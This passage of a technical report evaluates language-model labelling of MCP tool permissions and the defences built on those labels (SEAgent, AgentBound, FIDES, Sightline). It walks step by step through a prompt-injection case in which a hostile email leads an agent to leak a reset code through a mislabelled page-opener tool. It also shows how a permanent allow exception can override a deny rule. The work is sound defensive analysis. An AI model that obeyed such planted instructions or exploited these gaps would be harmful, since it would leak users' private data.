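4. If the answers differ, even about the type of mismatch, a third prompt gives the model both explanations and asks for a decision.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 11.2% of those with descriptions and 9.9% of all 19,200. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of servers.

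The two opposed prompts gave very different results on 400 tools that the researchers checked by hand. When asked whether description and code were consistent, the model found only 47% of the mismatches. It found all of them when asked whether the two were inconsistent, but about one in five of its alarms was false. The full procedure found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its alarms were correct. A developer who asks a model to confirm a proposed label may see a similar bias towards "yes".

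The 97% figure probably overstates how well DCIChecker works in everyday use, because Shi and colleagues checked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged tools (200 each). Among all the tools, the unflagged outnumber the flagged by about eight to one. Eight of the flagged tools they checked were actually consistent, and five of the unflagged ones had mismatches. If the same error rates hold for all 17,030 tools, DCIChecker caught about 1,830 real mismatches and missed about 380. It would then have found about 83% of the mismatches, and about 13% of all the tools would have one. This estimate rests on only five misses, so the 95% confidence interval for the number missed is wide, from about 120 to 870.

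### Which mismatches change a label

Shi and colleagues define seven types of mismatch and illustrate them with a file-search tool, which most of the examples describe as "Search local files by name". The last column shows the likely effect on a labelling model given only the description.

| Type | What the example tool does | Likely effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Also searches cloud storage | Under-labelling |
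| Overclaimed function | Claims to search local and cloud files, but searches only local ones | Over-labelling |
| Different function | Deletes the named file | Wrong labels, in either direction |
| Vague description | Searches files, under the description "Process local files" | "Unknown", or a guess |
| Undeclared resource use | Indexes the whole disk first | Usually none |
| Undeclared change | Opens the folder's permissions to every user | Under-labelling |
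| Undeclared data leak | Uploads the query to a remote server | Under-labelling |

Overclaimed functions were the most common type, at 35.4% of the flagged tools. They usually make labels too cautious, since a model will restrict a tool more than necessary if the description wrongly says it reaches the cloud. Overclaimed safeguards make labels too lenient if the model relies on them. One real tool's description said the user would have to approve each order to a currency exchange, but the code submitted the order directly. Another tool's description said it ran database queries "safely", but it ran any query it received and saved the changes. The labelling instructions should therefore require the model to ignore such safeguards unless the code confirms them.

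Undeclared side effects (the last three rows of the table) accounted for 24.8% of the flagged tools, which is about 470 tools, or just under 3% of those with descriptions. Some of these only use too much disk space or computing time, which a permission policy can ignore. But tools with undeclared functions also lead to under-labelling, and they are counted in a different group. So the share of descriptions that would cause a dangerous label is probably well below the headline 11%, though still high enough to affect several tools in a list of 200.

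The real cases include a tool that is described as converting a "local" PDF file but uploads the file to an outside service. A labeller reading only the description would answer "no" to "sends data out", but the correct answer is "yes". Another tool is described as only echoing a message, but it also adds a secret key from the computer's settings to its reply, which changes the answer to "reads private data" from "no" to "yes".

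Vague descriptions were the hardest type of mismatch to detect. In a test set that the researchers built by altering consistent tools, DCIChecker found 26 of the 40 vague descriptions but 237 of the 240 other mismatches. A labelling model needs only to detect that information is missing, which may be easier than deciding whether a description is too vague. Another real tool is described as "Process some data", and the model should answer "unknown" to almost every question about it.

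### Honest omissions and deceit

Most of these mismatches have plausible innocent explanations. A programmer may change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a tool's main purpose and not mention that it also keeps a log. The paper opens with a weather tool that stores each city the user asks about, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Its publisher may want the data for recommendations and see no need to disclose this. `get_report` is a similar case.

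The code rarely shows whether a publisher meant to deceive. The order tool's missing approval step could be a trap or an unfinished feature. Shi and colleagues count mismatches regardless of cause and avoid accusing individual developers.

The label should not depend on intent either, because the query leaves the company in both cases. Intent does affect how far the developer can trust the publisher's other evidence. An honest publisher will probably answer a question about the analytics call and correct the description, while a dishonest one can falsify the hints to match the description or write text meant to mislead the labelling model.

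Mismatches also cluster by server. Servers with three or more flagged tools made up only 8.3% of the sample but contained 60.3% of the mismatches. On servers with more than one flagged tool, about two thirds of those tools had the server's most common type of mismatch, perhaps because the same people wrote them from the same template. If a developer finds one undeclared analytics call, the other tools on that server are the best place to look for more.

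### Reading the code

A labeller that can read the source code doesn't have to rely on what the publisher says about a tool. The code of `get_report` makes a network request after the database query, and a model that reads it can label the tool correctly. Undeclared leaks are among the easier mismatches between code and description to find. DCIChecker found all 40 in the researchers' test set. Bandit, an ordinary security scanner for Python that does not look for such mismatches, flagged 31 of them.

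The model usually has a manageable amount of code to read. Shi and colleagues traced the calls of 9,975 tools and found that 63% used none of the project's other functions, while about 85% went no deeper than one further level. They found sensitive operations in only 4,479 of 19,200 tools, and nearly half of those operations were network calls. A developer short of time could have the model read the code of tools with sensitive operations first.

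Simple rules can do part of this work without a language model. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a program that searches tool metadata and Python source code for keywords and patterns. For example, a call to `subprocess.run` indicates that a tool can run commands, and opening a file in write mode indicates that it can change files. The program applies the same rules to metadata and code, so it can still find a capability that the description leaves out.

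The program reports the capabilities it finds, along with a risk score and advice on restricting the tool. For permission labels, the list of capabilities is more useful than the score, because a host cannot tell from the score whether a tool sends data out. A malicious test tool that could run commands, read and write files and use the network scored 42.5 out of 100, which counts as medium risk.

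Huang and colleagues also ran their rules on 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of tools with attack text in their descriptions, and detected 367 of them (74.7%). The 100% detection rate reported in the paper covers only samples with explicit indicators of a capability, which are the ones such rules should find. Keyword rules can raise false alarms on harmless code, and they miss operations that a programmer has disguised or called indirectly.

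The program also supports only some programming languages. On a public collection of nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the rules flagged both servers written in Python and none of the seven written in JavaScript, which the program cannot yet analyse. All seven scored zero. A developer who turned those zeros into "no" labels would be treating code as safe when the program had not analysed it.

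Even readable code may not show everything a tool does. If the analytics address is in a settings file, the code shows that the query is sent out but not where it goes. That is enough for the label but not for a list of approved destinations. The case is harder when a library sends the query, because `get_report` might contain only a line such as `track(query)`, with the network request inside someone else's package. DCIChecker does not follow calls into outside libraries, and 43.3% of the calls at its three-level limit led to one. Only 4.7% led to more of the project's own code, so tracing deeper within the project would add little.

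The developer often has no code to read for a remote server, because the program runs on the publisher's machine and the host only exchanges messages with it over the network. About half of the servers in Trofimov and Novikov's copy of the registry had a remote address. Some publishers post their source code, but the host cannot confirm through MCP that the server runs that version.

### Running the tool

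A test run can reveal what a tool does without anyone reading its code. mcp-sec-audit starts the server in a sandbox and sends inputs to its tools, including hostile ones such as hidden shell commands. A monitor in the Linux kernel records the commands, file operations and network connections that follow. For `get_report`, it would record a connection to an address missing from the description, even if a library made the connection.

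This method flagged all nine servers, including the seven in JavaScript. But all nine were vulnerable by design, so Huang and colleagues could not measure how often it flags harmless servers. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The monitor may have picked up something the five have in common, such as the way they start, rather than their flaws. Testing it on harmless JavaScript servers would show whether it did.

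A run covers only the parts of the program that its inputs reach. Suppose the publisher of `get_report` has it send an analytics request on one call in a thousand, chosen at random. A hundred test calls would miss the request about 90% of the time, and the developer would need about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it once. More calls will not help if the request depends on a condition the tests never meet, such as a certain date or a customer name that exists only in the real database. Someone reading the code could find that branch without triggering it.

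The test set-up can also hide behaviour. If the sandbox has no sales database, `get_report` may stop with an error before the analytics call. It may also reject a hostile input at the start. A useful test therefore needs realistic inputs and a stand-in database. Preparing these for each tool is the main reason that running a tool takes more work than reading it.

Sandboxes help least with remote servers, because the developer can monitor only the traffic to and from the publisher. If `get_report` ran remotely, the publisher's machine would call the analytics service directly, and the developer could not observe that call. Repeated calls may also reach different machines. Since its July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol has allowed any request to go to any copy of a server, and a publisher could have two versions running during an update.

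Every remote tool sends its inputs to its publisher. If the publisher already holds the company's sales records, sending it a customer's name reveals little, but a stolen password in the same field would still reach someone who should not have it. The cautious label for a remote `get_report` is therefore "sends data out: yes", even if nobody ever learns about the analytics service.

### Combining the evidence

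One network request in the code or one connection during a test is enough to justify labelling a tool as sending data out, whatever its publisher declares. A "no" is harder to justify, because each kind of evidence can miss something. But if the model answered "unknown" whenever a tool might have an undisclosed side effect, it would have to do so for every tool it knew only from a description.

A practical solution is to store the basis for each label next to the label. For the version of `get_report` that runs on the company's own computer, the entries might look like this:

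| Evidence | "Sends data out" | Basis to record |
|---|---|---|
| Description and hints | no | publisher's account only |
| Test run without a database | no | publisher's account only; the tool stopped with an error |
| Test run with a stand-in database | yes | connection to an undeclared address |
| Source code | yes | network request after the database query |
| Installation that can reach only the sales database | no | the network blocks every other connection |

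The host can then treat a "no" based only on what the publisher says differently from one based on a network restriction. It might accept the publisher's word for an agent that handles only public data, but require evidence from the code or a restriction before the tool runs alongside private mail.

The "no" in the last row is the only one in the table that does not depend on finding everything the tool might do. With the restriction in place, the analytics call fails and the password stays inside the company, even if the labelling model never sees the code. Model Context Protocol likewise recommends network controls or sandboxing, rather than annotations, when a developer needs to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

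## Measuring how often the labels are right

Researchers usually measure how often a model's labels are right by having people label the same tools and comparing the answers. Ji and colleagues did this for SEAgent's five attributes. They gave a group of people and OpenAI's o1 (the December 2024 version) the same information about the function, inputs and outputs of each tool in the InjecAgent benchmark. The people and the model then labelled the tools independently.

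| Attribute | Tools with the same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 79 of 79 | 1.00 |
| Action | 74 of 79 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | 73 of 79 | 0.77 |
| Privacy | 74 of 79 | 0.87 |
| Integrity | 76 of 79 | 0.92 |
| Overall | 376 of 395 labels | 0.95 |

The kappas are as published, and the counts come from the full list of labels in the paper's appendix. The paper reports 80 tools, but the list has 79, and using 79 reproduces every published kappa.

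### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers can agree on most tools without looking at them closely, if nearly all the tools deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of tools on which the two labellers agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same number of "high", "moderate" and "low" labels but assigned them to tools at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

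For sensitivity, the people labelled 62 tools high, 7 moderate and 10 low. The model labelled 66 high, 5 moderate and 8 low. They agreed on 73 of the 79 tools, so p_o is 0.924. Chance agreement is

p_e = (62 × 66 + 7 × 5 + 10 × 8) / 79² = 4,207 / 6,241 = 0.674

and kappa is (0.924 − 0.674) / (1 − 0.674) = 0.77. The model therefore covered about three quarters of the distance from chance to complete agreement. A labeller who marked every tool "high" without reading anything would have agreed with the people on 62 tools, or 78%, and would have had a kappa of zero.

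The overall kappa of 0.95 overstates the agreement. It matches the result of treating all 395 labels as answers to one question with 13 possible values. This lowers chance agreement to 0.12, because a random labeller could then answer "read" to a question about privacy. The plain average of the five kappas is 0.89.

This form of kappa also counts every disagreement equally. If people labelled a tool "execute", a model label of "write" counts as much against the model as "read" does, although SEAgent's published rules treat write and execute alike. Merging those two values reduces the disagreements about actions from five to one and raises kappa from 0.89 to 0.97. For a permission system, the direction of the model's errors matters more.

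### Which way the model erred

The published labels contain 19 disagreements between the model and the people, across 17 tools. In four of these disagreements, the model chose "write" and the people chose "execute", which makes no difference under the published rules.

In 12 others, the model labelled more cautiously than the people did. For example, it labelled a tool that looks up GitHub users as having high sensitivity and personal output, while the people chose low sensitivity and general output. It also treated a user's saved payment methods as unfiltered output, while the people treated them as trusted. If the people were right, the model over-labelled in these cases, which may lead to needless blocks or questions.

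The remaining three labels, on two tools, are less restrictive than the people's. Two are the action and sensitivity labels for `WebBrowserNavigateTo`, the web page opener discussed earlier. The third is for the output of `FacebookManagerUpdateUserProfile`, which the model labelled general and the people labelled personal.

These counts yield the recall for each dangerous label, which is the share of tools deserving the label that receive it. The table treats the people's labels as correct. Its last column gives the upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall.

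| Dangerous label | Tools that deserve it | Missed by the model | Added wrongly | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes or executes | 33 | 1 | 0 | 15.8% |
| Moderate or high sensitivity | 69 | 1 | 3 | 7.8% |
| Personal output | 42 | 1 | 4 | 12.6% |
| Unfiltered output | 45 | 0 | 3 | 7.9% |

The model missed one of the 33 tools that write or execute, a rate of 3%, but the interval for the true rate runs from 0.08% to 15.8%. If 80 of Kellogg's 200 tools can change something, the model would probably catch all 80 at the lower rate and miss about 13 at the upper rate. The experiment therefore shows little more than that the model doesn't miss such tools constantly.

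Even this interval assumes that the developer's tools resemble InjecAgent's and that errors occur at random. The miss on the web page opener probably wasn't random, since SEAgent's prompt makes it more likely. The model may make the same mistake on every tool of this kind.

### What the experiment leaves open

Ji and colleagues treat the human label as correct wherever it differs from the model's, but some of the human labels are doubtful. The human labellers gave low sensitivity to reading events from a shared calendar, although they agreed that the output was personal and the written criteria count reading private data as highly sensitive. The model's label of "high" fits the criteria better. The supposed miss on the Facebook tool may also be a human error, because the labellers marked the output of a similar tool, which updates a user's data at the genetics company 23andMe, as general.

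The published list has only one human label per attribute, so it doesn't show how often the annotators agreed. If two careful people would disagree on 5% of the labels, a model that disagrees with one of them on 5% may be as good as a person.

Agreement can also hide mistakes that the people and the model share, such as the label "local" for `TerminalExecute`. Both worked from the descriptions alone. If a description leaves out an upload to an outside server, both will give the same wrong label even if they read it carefully, and the comparison will count it as a success. Shi and colleagues found omissions of this kind on real servers, as described earlier.

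InjecAgent's tools are unusually easy to label from their descriptions. Many of them belong to services such as Gmail, Dropbox, Amazon and Venmo, which appear in a language model's training data. A company's internal tool called `sync_v2` would not. The tools in the paper's threat model also come from a trusted supplier, so the test includes no deliberately misleading descriptions.

The human raters also marked 62 of the benchmark's 79 tools as highly sensitive. False alarms would have more chances to occur in a list of mostly harmless tools. SEAgent has no label for sending data out, so the experiment doesn't measure the label that a rule against data theft needs most.

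The model is also old. A newer one may make fewer mistakes, but we can't tell how many fewer from general benchmark scores, because some of the errors come from the criteria.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their benchmarks succeeded against SEAgent, but for the InjecAgent tests they used the human label wherever the model's differed. The result therefore applies to corrected labels and doesn't fill the gaps described above.

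### Permissions generated from source code

A model that reads the code can avoid some of the errors that come from poor descriptions. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write a list of permissions, called a manifest, for each of 296 popular MCP servers. GPT-5 mini read each server's code and documentation and drafted five manifests, which GPT-5 merged into one. The researchers ran the process with two sets of permissions, for a total of $99.25, or about 17 cents a manifest.

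AgentBound runs each server in a sandbox and blocks access to any resource that the manifest doesn't list. The permissions cover actions such as reading files, running system commands and connecting to the network. They apply to a whole server, so they can't treat a tool that reads mail differently from one that sends it.

To check the manifests, two of the researchers wrote their own for 48 of the servers, 24 each, spending about 20 minutes on each server. Each server had 17 possible permissions, giving 816 yes-or-no decisions to compare. The generated manifests matched the human ones on 787 of those decisions, or 96.4%, and 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely.

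Most of those decisions are easy, because hardly any server needs a microphone or Bluetooth. In the generated manifests for all 296 servers, a server has on average about three of the four most common permissions, and the others are much rarer. If servers need three or four permissions on average, a program that always answered "no" would match about three quarters of the human decisions.

In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the model left out a permission that the people had listed. Bühler and colleagues report a recall of 0.96, which is hard to reconcile with that count. For recall to be that high, the people would have had to list about 575 permissions, or 12 of the 17 for an average server. With three or four per server, recall would be between about 0.86 and 0.89.

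These omissions are less dangerous in AgentBound than they would be in a labelling system. AgentBound blocks whatever the manifest omits, so a missing network permission may stop the server from working but can't leak anything. If a developer reused the manifest as a set of capability labels, the host would treat the server as unable to reach the network. The instructions for generating manifests call for the minimal set of permissions, and the merging step mostly removes permissions that appeared in the drafts. Both choices suit a sandbox, but for labels a developer would do better to keep every dangerous capability that appears in any draft until someone has ruled it out.

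The paper's headline accuracy, 80.9%, comes from a different check. The researchers sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 servers and asked whether the manifests were correct and complete. Seventy-one didn't reply. Of the rest, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it and 4 were still discussing it. The 80.9% is the 17 acceptances out of 21 settled cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 95%.

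None of the maintainers reported a missing permission, so the paper puts recall at 100% for this check. But the researchers found 23 omissions for the 48 of these 96 servers that had hand-written manifests. The maintainers who replied may have received better manifests than the others. People also spot a wrong entry in a list more easily than a missing one, which is a good reason to have them write their own labels before they see the model's.

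The choice of permissions affected accuracy too. When Bühler and colleagues gave the model Android's list of permissions instead of AgentBound's, it assigned some servers permissions such as reading text messages or using the camera. Those servers can do such things only by sending commands to a phone connected to the computer, so the permission they need is to run system commands, which is on AgentBound's list.

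### Labelling at a larger scale

Stein tested labels on a broader range of tools. Fourteen checkers with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning worked without seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels. Eight labelled a random sample of 100 tools, and the other six labelled 100 whole servers.

For 81% of tools, the checkers agreed with the model on whether the tool perceives (reads data), reasons (analyses it) or acts (changes something outside the agent). Agreement on SEAgent's action attribute was 94%. The two studies used different models, labels and people, so the gap has no single explanation, but tools from little-known public servers are probably harder to label than Gmail's.

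The paper reports a kappa of 0.7 alongside the 81%. It presents its kappas as agreement among the checkers in one place but sets them beside the agreement with the model in another, so it is unclear which they measure. If the kappas measure agreement among the checkers, then even trained people often disagree about what a tool does, and no model could agree with all of them.

Agreement was lower, at 72% with a kappa of 0.3, on whether a server gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's data, or a general one, such as the open web. This is worrying for permissions, because general tools such as browsers and code runners can do almost anything. However, the checkers had to judge how broad a server is, a vaguer question than whether a tool can open any web address.

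The published percentages don't show the direction of the errors. Stein's purpose was to track how the mix of tools changes over time, and for that, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. They don't cancel out in a permission system, because if the model fails to label a mail sender as one, mislabelling a calculator as a mail sender doesn't make the agent any safer.

### Why attack tests are no substitute

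A developer might prefer to test the whole system with simulated attacks instead of checking the labels. Li and colleagues, for example, report that ToolFence cut the success rate of attacks on an agent using the model Qwen3-max from 21.2% to zero on the AgentDojo benchmark. The success rate on users' ordinary tasks fell by 2 percentage points.

Such a test is necessary because it measures what the user cares about. But a wrong label affects the result only if an attack uses the mislabelled tool and no other part of the defence stops the attack. ToolFence also checks where sensitive inputs came from, which can hide a labelling error when the attack needs a forbidden input. The result also depends on the benchmark's tools, and a developer's own tools need their own labels.

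### Building a test set

A developer can measure a labelling model's accuracy on their own tools, but the hardest part is finding enough dangerous tools to test it on. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools on public MCP servers for the three capabilities in Willison's trifecta and flagged 1,062 of them, or 8.7%. At that rate, a random sample of 200 tools would contain about 17 flagged ones, perhaps only five or six for each capability. A model that misses a fifth of all tools that send data out would still have about a one-in-four chance of labelling all six correctly.

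The next table shows how many tools with a given dangerous label the test must include for the developer to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below a chosen limit.

| Misses in the test | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

A limit of 5% is a realistic aim for most developers, and testing for it requires at least 59 dangerous tools per label. One tool can count towards several labels. A developer with 200 tools may have fewer than 59 that send data out. They can add similar tools from public servers, but the result then depends on how closely those tools resemble their own. People could also label all 200 tools by hand, though the test would still be useful for tools added later.

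**Sampling.** The sample should include tools the model didn't label dangerous, because any dangerous tools it missed are among them. A keyword scan of the code or a second model can suggest which of these to check. The developer should also check a random selection of the tools that nothing has flagged.

The score has to reflect how many tools each group contains. Suppose a developer has 2,000 tools and the model labels 200 of them "sends data out". People check 100 of these and find that 90 really do send data out. They also check 100 of the other 1,800 and find 2 that send data out. Among the checked tools alone, the model caught 90 of 92, or 98%. Across the whole list, it caught about 180 and missed about 36, a recall of 83%.

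The estimate of 36 misses rests on two tools, so the true number could be anywhere from 4 to about 127. Checking more of the unflagged tools, especially those whose code makes network calls, would narrow this range.

**Human labels.** Two people should label each tool separately, without seeing the model's answers or each other's. They should have more evidence than the model gets, including the source code where it exists and details of the installation. Otherwise a misleading description will fool them and the model in the same way. This takes longer than reading descriptions, and the AgentBound study's figure of 20 minutes per server is a reasonable first estimate.

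The developer can then calculate kappa between the two people for each label. If kappa is low, the criterion probably needs rewriting before the developer uses it to judge the model. The two people can discuss their remaining disagreements, or a third person can settle them. Either way, the original answers are worth keeping because they show which labels are hard.

Each dangerous label needs its own recall and false-alarm count, because an average over all labels can hide a failure on the one that matters, as AgentBound's 816 decisions show. Counting the tools with every label right also helps. In SEAgent's experiment, the model matched people on 95% of labels, but it matched them on every label for only 62 of 79 tools (78%).

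"Unknown" labels need a separate count because, where the host treats them as "yes", a model that labelled every tool "unknown" would have perfect recall but be useless.

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Labelling the whole test set five times shows which labels change between runs. If the model misses a tool's danger in one run out of five, purely at random, three runs will all miss it less than 1% of the time. The developer can therefore run the model three times and apply the dangerous label if any run proposes it, though this produces more false alarms.

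Repeating the labelling doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time. If the criteria lead it to mislabel a tool that opens web pages as "read", it may do so in all five runs, and the perfect consistency will look like confidence.

**Altered wording.** The developer can extend the renaming test described earlier to the rest of the definition, for example by replacing "Gmail" with an invented company or rephrasing a description. The labels should stay the same. If recall drops when well-known names are removed, the model was relying on information about the service from its training, and it will probably do worse on internal tools.

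The opposite test changes one relevant fact, such as who can read the channel that `post_update` writes to, and little else. The label for sending data out should then change. If the model gives both versions the same label, it is probably not using the fact that determines the label.

Developers usually improve the criteria by looking at the model's mistakes, as Kellogg did with his spreadsheet. After several rounds, the criteria may fit the tools used in those revisions better than other tools. The developer should therefore set aside part of the test set at the start and use it only after the criteria are final. This part should consist of whole servers, because tools on one server often share wording and code. If the result leads to another change in the criteria, the developer will need previously unused tools for the next measurement.

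## What a wrong label permits or blocks

How much harm the misses can do depends on the policy, so a developer can't judge it from a miss rate of 3% alone. SEAgent's decisions stay the same when the model confuses write with execute. But if the model mislabels `WebBrowserNavigateTo`, the tool that opens web pages, none of SEAgent's rules restricts that tool any more.

### One mislabelled tool, traced through SEAgent

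SEAgent records the flow of information during a task as a graph. Before each tool call, its decision engine compares the graph's paths with rules that can deny the call, allow it or ask the user. The engine checks the most specific rules first and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of new mail. One message, from an attacker, tells the agent to open a web address ending in the password reset code from another message. Opening that address would send the code to the attacker's server. The agent calls `GmailReadEmail` and then requests `WebBrowserNavigateTo`, so the path runs from the first tool through the agent to the second.

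SEAgent's rule against prompt injection denies the request only if four conditions all hold.

| Condition | With the people's labels | With the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| The mail reader is external | yes | yes |
| The mail reader's output is unfiltered | yes | yes |
| The page opener writes or executes | yes (execute) | no (read) |
| The page opener has moderate or high sensitivity | yes (moderate) | no (low) |
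| Result | deny | no match, so allow |

Either of the model's two mistakes would have been enough to let the call through.

The three other rules that Ji and colleagues publish don't help. The rule against data theft applies only to `send_email`. Another covers text from an unverified document database, and the last covers messages from unverified agents, so neither applies to an email. Both also exempt tools labelled as low sensitivity, so the wrong label leaves the page opener unprotected against hostile text from those two sources as well.

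The damage is limited to what the page opener can do. The model labelled the page opener's output as external and unfiltered, as the human labellers did, so SEAgent would still block a bank transfer that a hostile page prompted. A wrong label on a source would be worse. If the mail reader's output were labelled "trusted", the injection rule would not apply to hostile mail, whichever tool the agent called next.

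A stricter default might not correct the mistake. A developer could have the engine block every call that no rule allows, but would then need rules to let harmless calls through. An obvious rule would allow any tool labelled as read-only and low-sensitivity. That would still allow the page opener, because the model gave it both labels.

### Attack tests with corrected labels

Ji and colleagues report that no attack from InjecAgent or AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent. Against an agent without defences, 7% to 46% of InjecAgent's attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm, as did 39% of AgentDojo's. When the researchers put InjecAgent's malicious instructions into a document database instead of a tool's output, 50% to 80% of the attacks succeeded without defences and none succeeded against SEAgent.

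These results are conditional on the tools being "properly labeled". People had corrected the model's labels for InjecAgent and checked its labels for AgentDojo. Ji and colleagues don't report a test with unreviewed labels.

Such a test might also have produced a zero on InjecAgent. In its data-theft attacks, the stolen data leave through `GmailSendEmail`, which the model labelled exactly as the people did. The model under-labelled only one sink, the page opener. Unless an attack used that tool, SEAgent would have blocked the same calls with the model's labels as with the people's, and the mistake would not have shown up in the perfect score.

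In tests where instructions planted in the document database aimed to cause physical harm, SEAgent's rules intervened in 79% of cases, close to the 80% in which the undefended agent carried out the attack. So in most cases the agent had already followed the attacker's instruction and requested a forbidden call. The only rule that covers text from such a database exempts low-sensitivity tools, so the call would have gone through if the target tool had been wrongly labelled "low".

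### Two blocked tasks and a trusted Wikipedia

Restrictive labels can also block harmless tasks. Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks with 52 tools and no attacks, and it wrongly blocked two. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The Wikipedia tool was external and unfiltered, so the injection rule blocked the second step.

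Both tasks needed at least three tools, and the false-alarm rate for tasks of that size was 5.13%. It was zero for smaller tasks, but a task with only one tool call can't trigger a rule that requires a source followed by a sink. The injection rule also ignores local sources, and many of API-Bank's tools are labelled "local", including those that look up meetings and reminders. A stranger may have written the title of a meeting, so the rule could miss an injection there. Extending it to cover such tools would probably block more ordinary tasks.

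Ji and colleagues suggest that in real use, labelling the Wikipedia tool "trusted" would prevent the two false alarms. But their own labelling prompt requires the model to mark everything published through public channels as unfiltered, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. Volunteers remove many bad edits, but a planted instruction only has to stay up until the agent reads it. The new label would also apply to every later action, so a sentence planted in an article could prompt a bank transfer as easily as a false health record.

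The "unfiltered" label is therefore right, but the rule is too strict for these two tasks. The simplest change is for SEAgent to ask the user instead of denying the call. Its question to the user includes the path the information took and a short description of the rule. A developer should add the proposed health record to that question, because without it the user can't tell a correct entry from a planted one.

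SEAgent's prompt to the user also offers the option "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception for that exact path. This is narrower than trusting Wikipedia everywhere, but under the published algorithm it can also allow a call that another rule would deny. Suppose the agent reads a hostile email and a Wikipedia article during the same task, then tries to write to the health record. The graph contains a path to the record from each source. The exception is the most specific rule, so the engine checks it first, finds the Wikipedia path and allows the call, without reaching the rule that would have denied it because of the email. A safer engine would check every path to the tool and allow the call only if none of them is forbidden.

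### How restrictive labels spread

A single restrictive label can affect many later calls. A language model may use anything in its context when it writes a tool's inputs, so a cautious host gives each call the combined labels of everything the agent has read.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how labels combine. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a piece of data, and a text based on two documents may go only to people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document but only Ana and Ben may read the other, an agent that has read both can no longer write to Carla, even about the document she is allowed to see. Trust labels combine similarly, so one untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted.

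Suppose a labeller wrongly marks a currency converter's output as untrusted text. If the mail assistant described earlier has private mail in its context and converts one price, it will need approval to send every later message in the session. Security researchers call this spread of unnecessary labels "label creep".

SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph that records where its data came from after each user request, so that a web search for one request doesn't block an unrelated action in the next. Clearing only the graph would be unsafe, because hostile text could stay in the context with no record of its origin. A separate language model selects the earlier results that a new request needs, and SEAgent puts them back into the graph with their sources.

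This selection seems to make the agent's tool calls less accurate. On API-Bank's original multi-turn conversations, an average of 68.3% of the calls were correct with SEAgent and 73.0% without it.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps data with restrictive labels out of the context. If a tool's result would tighten the context's label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, so it can send someone a report without reading it.

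Hiding a tool's result doesn't work if the agent's next step depends on what the result contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user asking the agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. For such requests, FIDES can have a second model, which has no tools, read the hidden result and answer in a fixed format. A narrow format, such as a date or a yes or no, leaves little room for an injected instruction.

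With its policy enforced, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. It stopped every injection attack in the benchmark, but only with the policy enforced, so hiding data was not enough by itself.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the labels of inputs that the model didn't use, after the model has written its output. For example, an agent may have a web page in its context but write an email that uses nothing from it. Sightline estimates which inputs the model used from its attention, the weights that control how much each new word draws on earlier ones. A model also attends to text it doesn't use, so Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. Xu and colleagues then use more labelled examples to set a threshold that limits how often Sightline drops the label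 of an input the model used.

Sightline was tested on 120 steps in which an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, called tools while under attack in AgentDojo. With the threshold set for a miss rate of at most 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38.3% for the best of seven other methods. Its measured miss rate was 3.9%.

Xu and colleagues also applied a policy that blocks consequential calls with an untrusted label, and none of the 34 attack calls got through. With so few calls, the 95% confidence interval for the share that would get through extends to about 10%.

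The limit on misses also holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can write text unlike those cases. Xu and colleagues prove that part of a model can give an input almost no attention even when changing that input would flip the output. They found no such input in their Qwen3-8B data, but those data came from ordinary programs, not from attackers trying to produce one.

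If a labeller wrongly marks a source as trusted, neither FIDES nor Sightline can make up for the error. FIDES would put any hostile text from that source straight into the context, and Sightline would have no "untrusted" label to keep.

### How misses add up across tools

People tend to notice over-labelling because it interrupts their work, and they complain. When a sink is missed, no one's work is interrupted, so the error can stay in the list until someone exploits it.

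In SEAgent's labelling experiment, the model missed one (3%) of the 33 tools that write or execute. If a model misses each sink with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of n sinks is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

| Miss rate per sink | 10 sinks | 33 sinks | 60 sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 28% | 45% |
| 3% | 26% | 63% | 84% |
| 5% | 40% | 82% | 95% |

At a miss rate of 3%, a developer with 60 sinks should expect about two misses. But the true rate could be anywhere in the confidence interval given earlier, from 0.08% to 15.8%. Across that range, the chance of at least one miss among 33 sinks rises from under 3% to over 99%.

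Testing alone can't reduce this risk to a comfortable level. For the chance of any miss among 60 sinks to be below 5%, the model would have to miss fewer than about one sink in 1,170. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the model on about 3,500 sinks without a miss.

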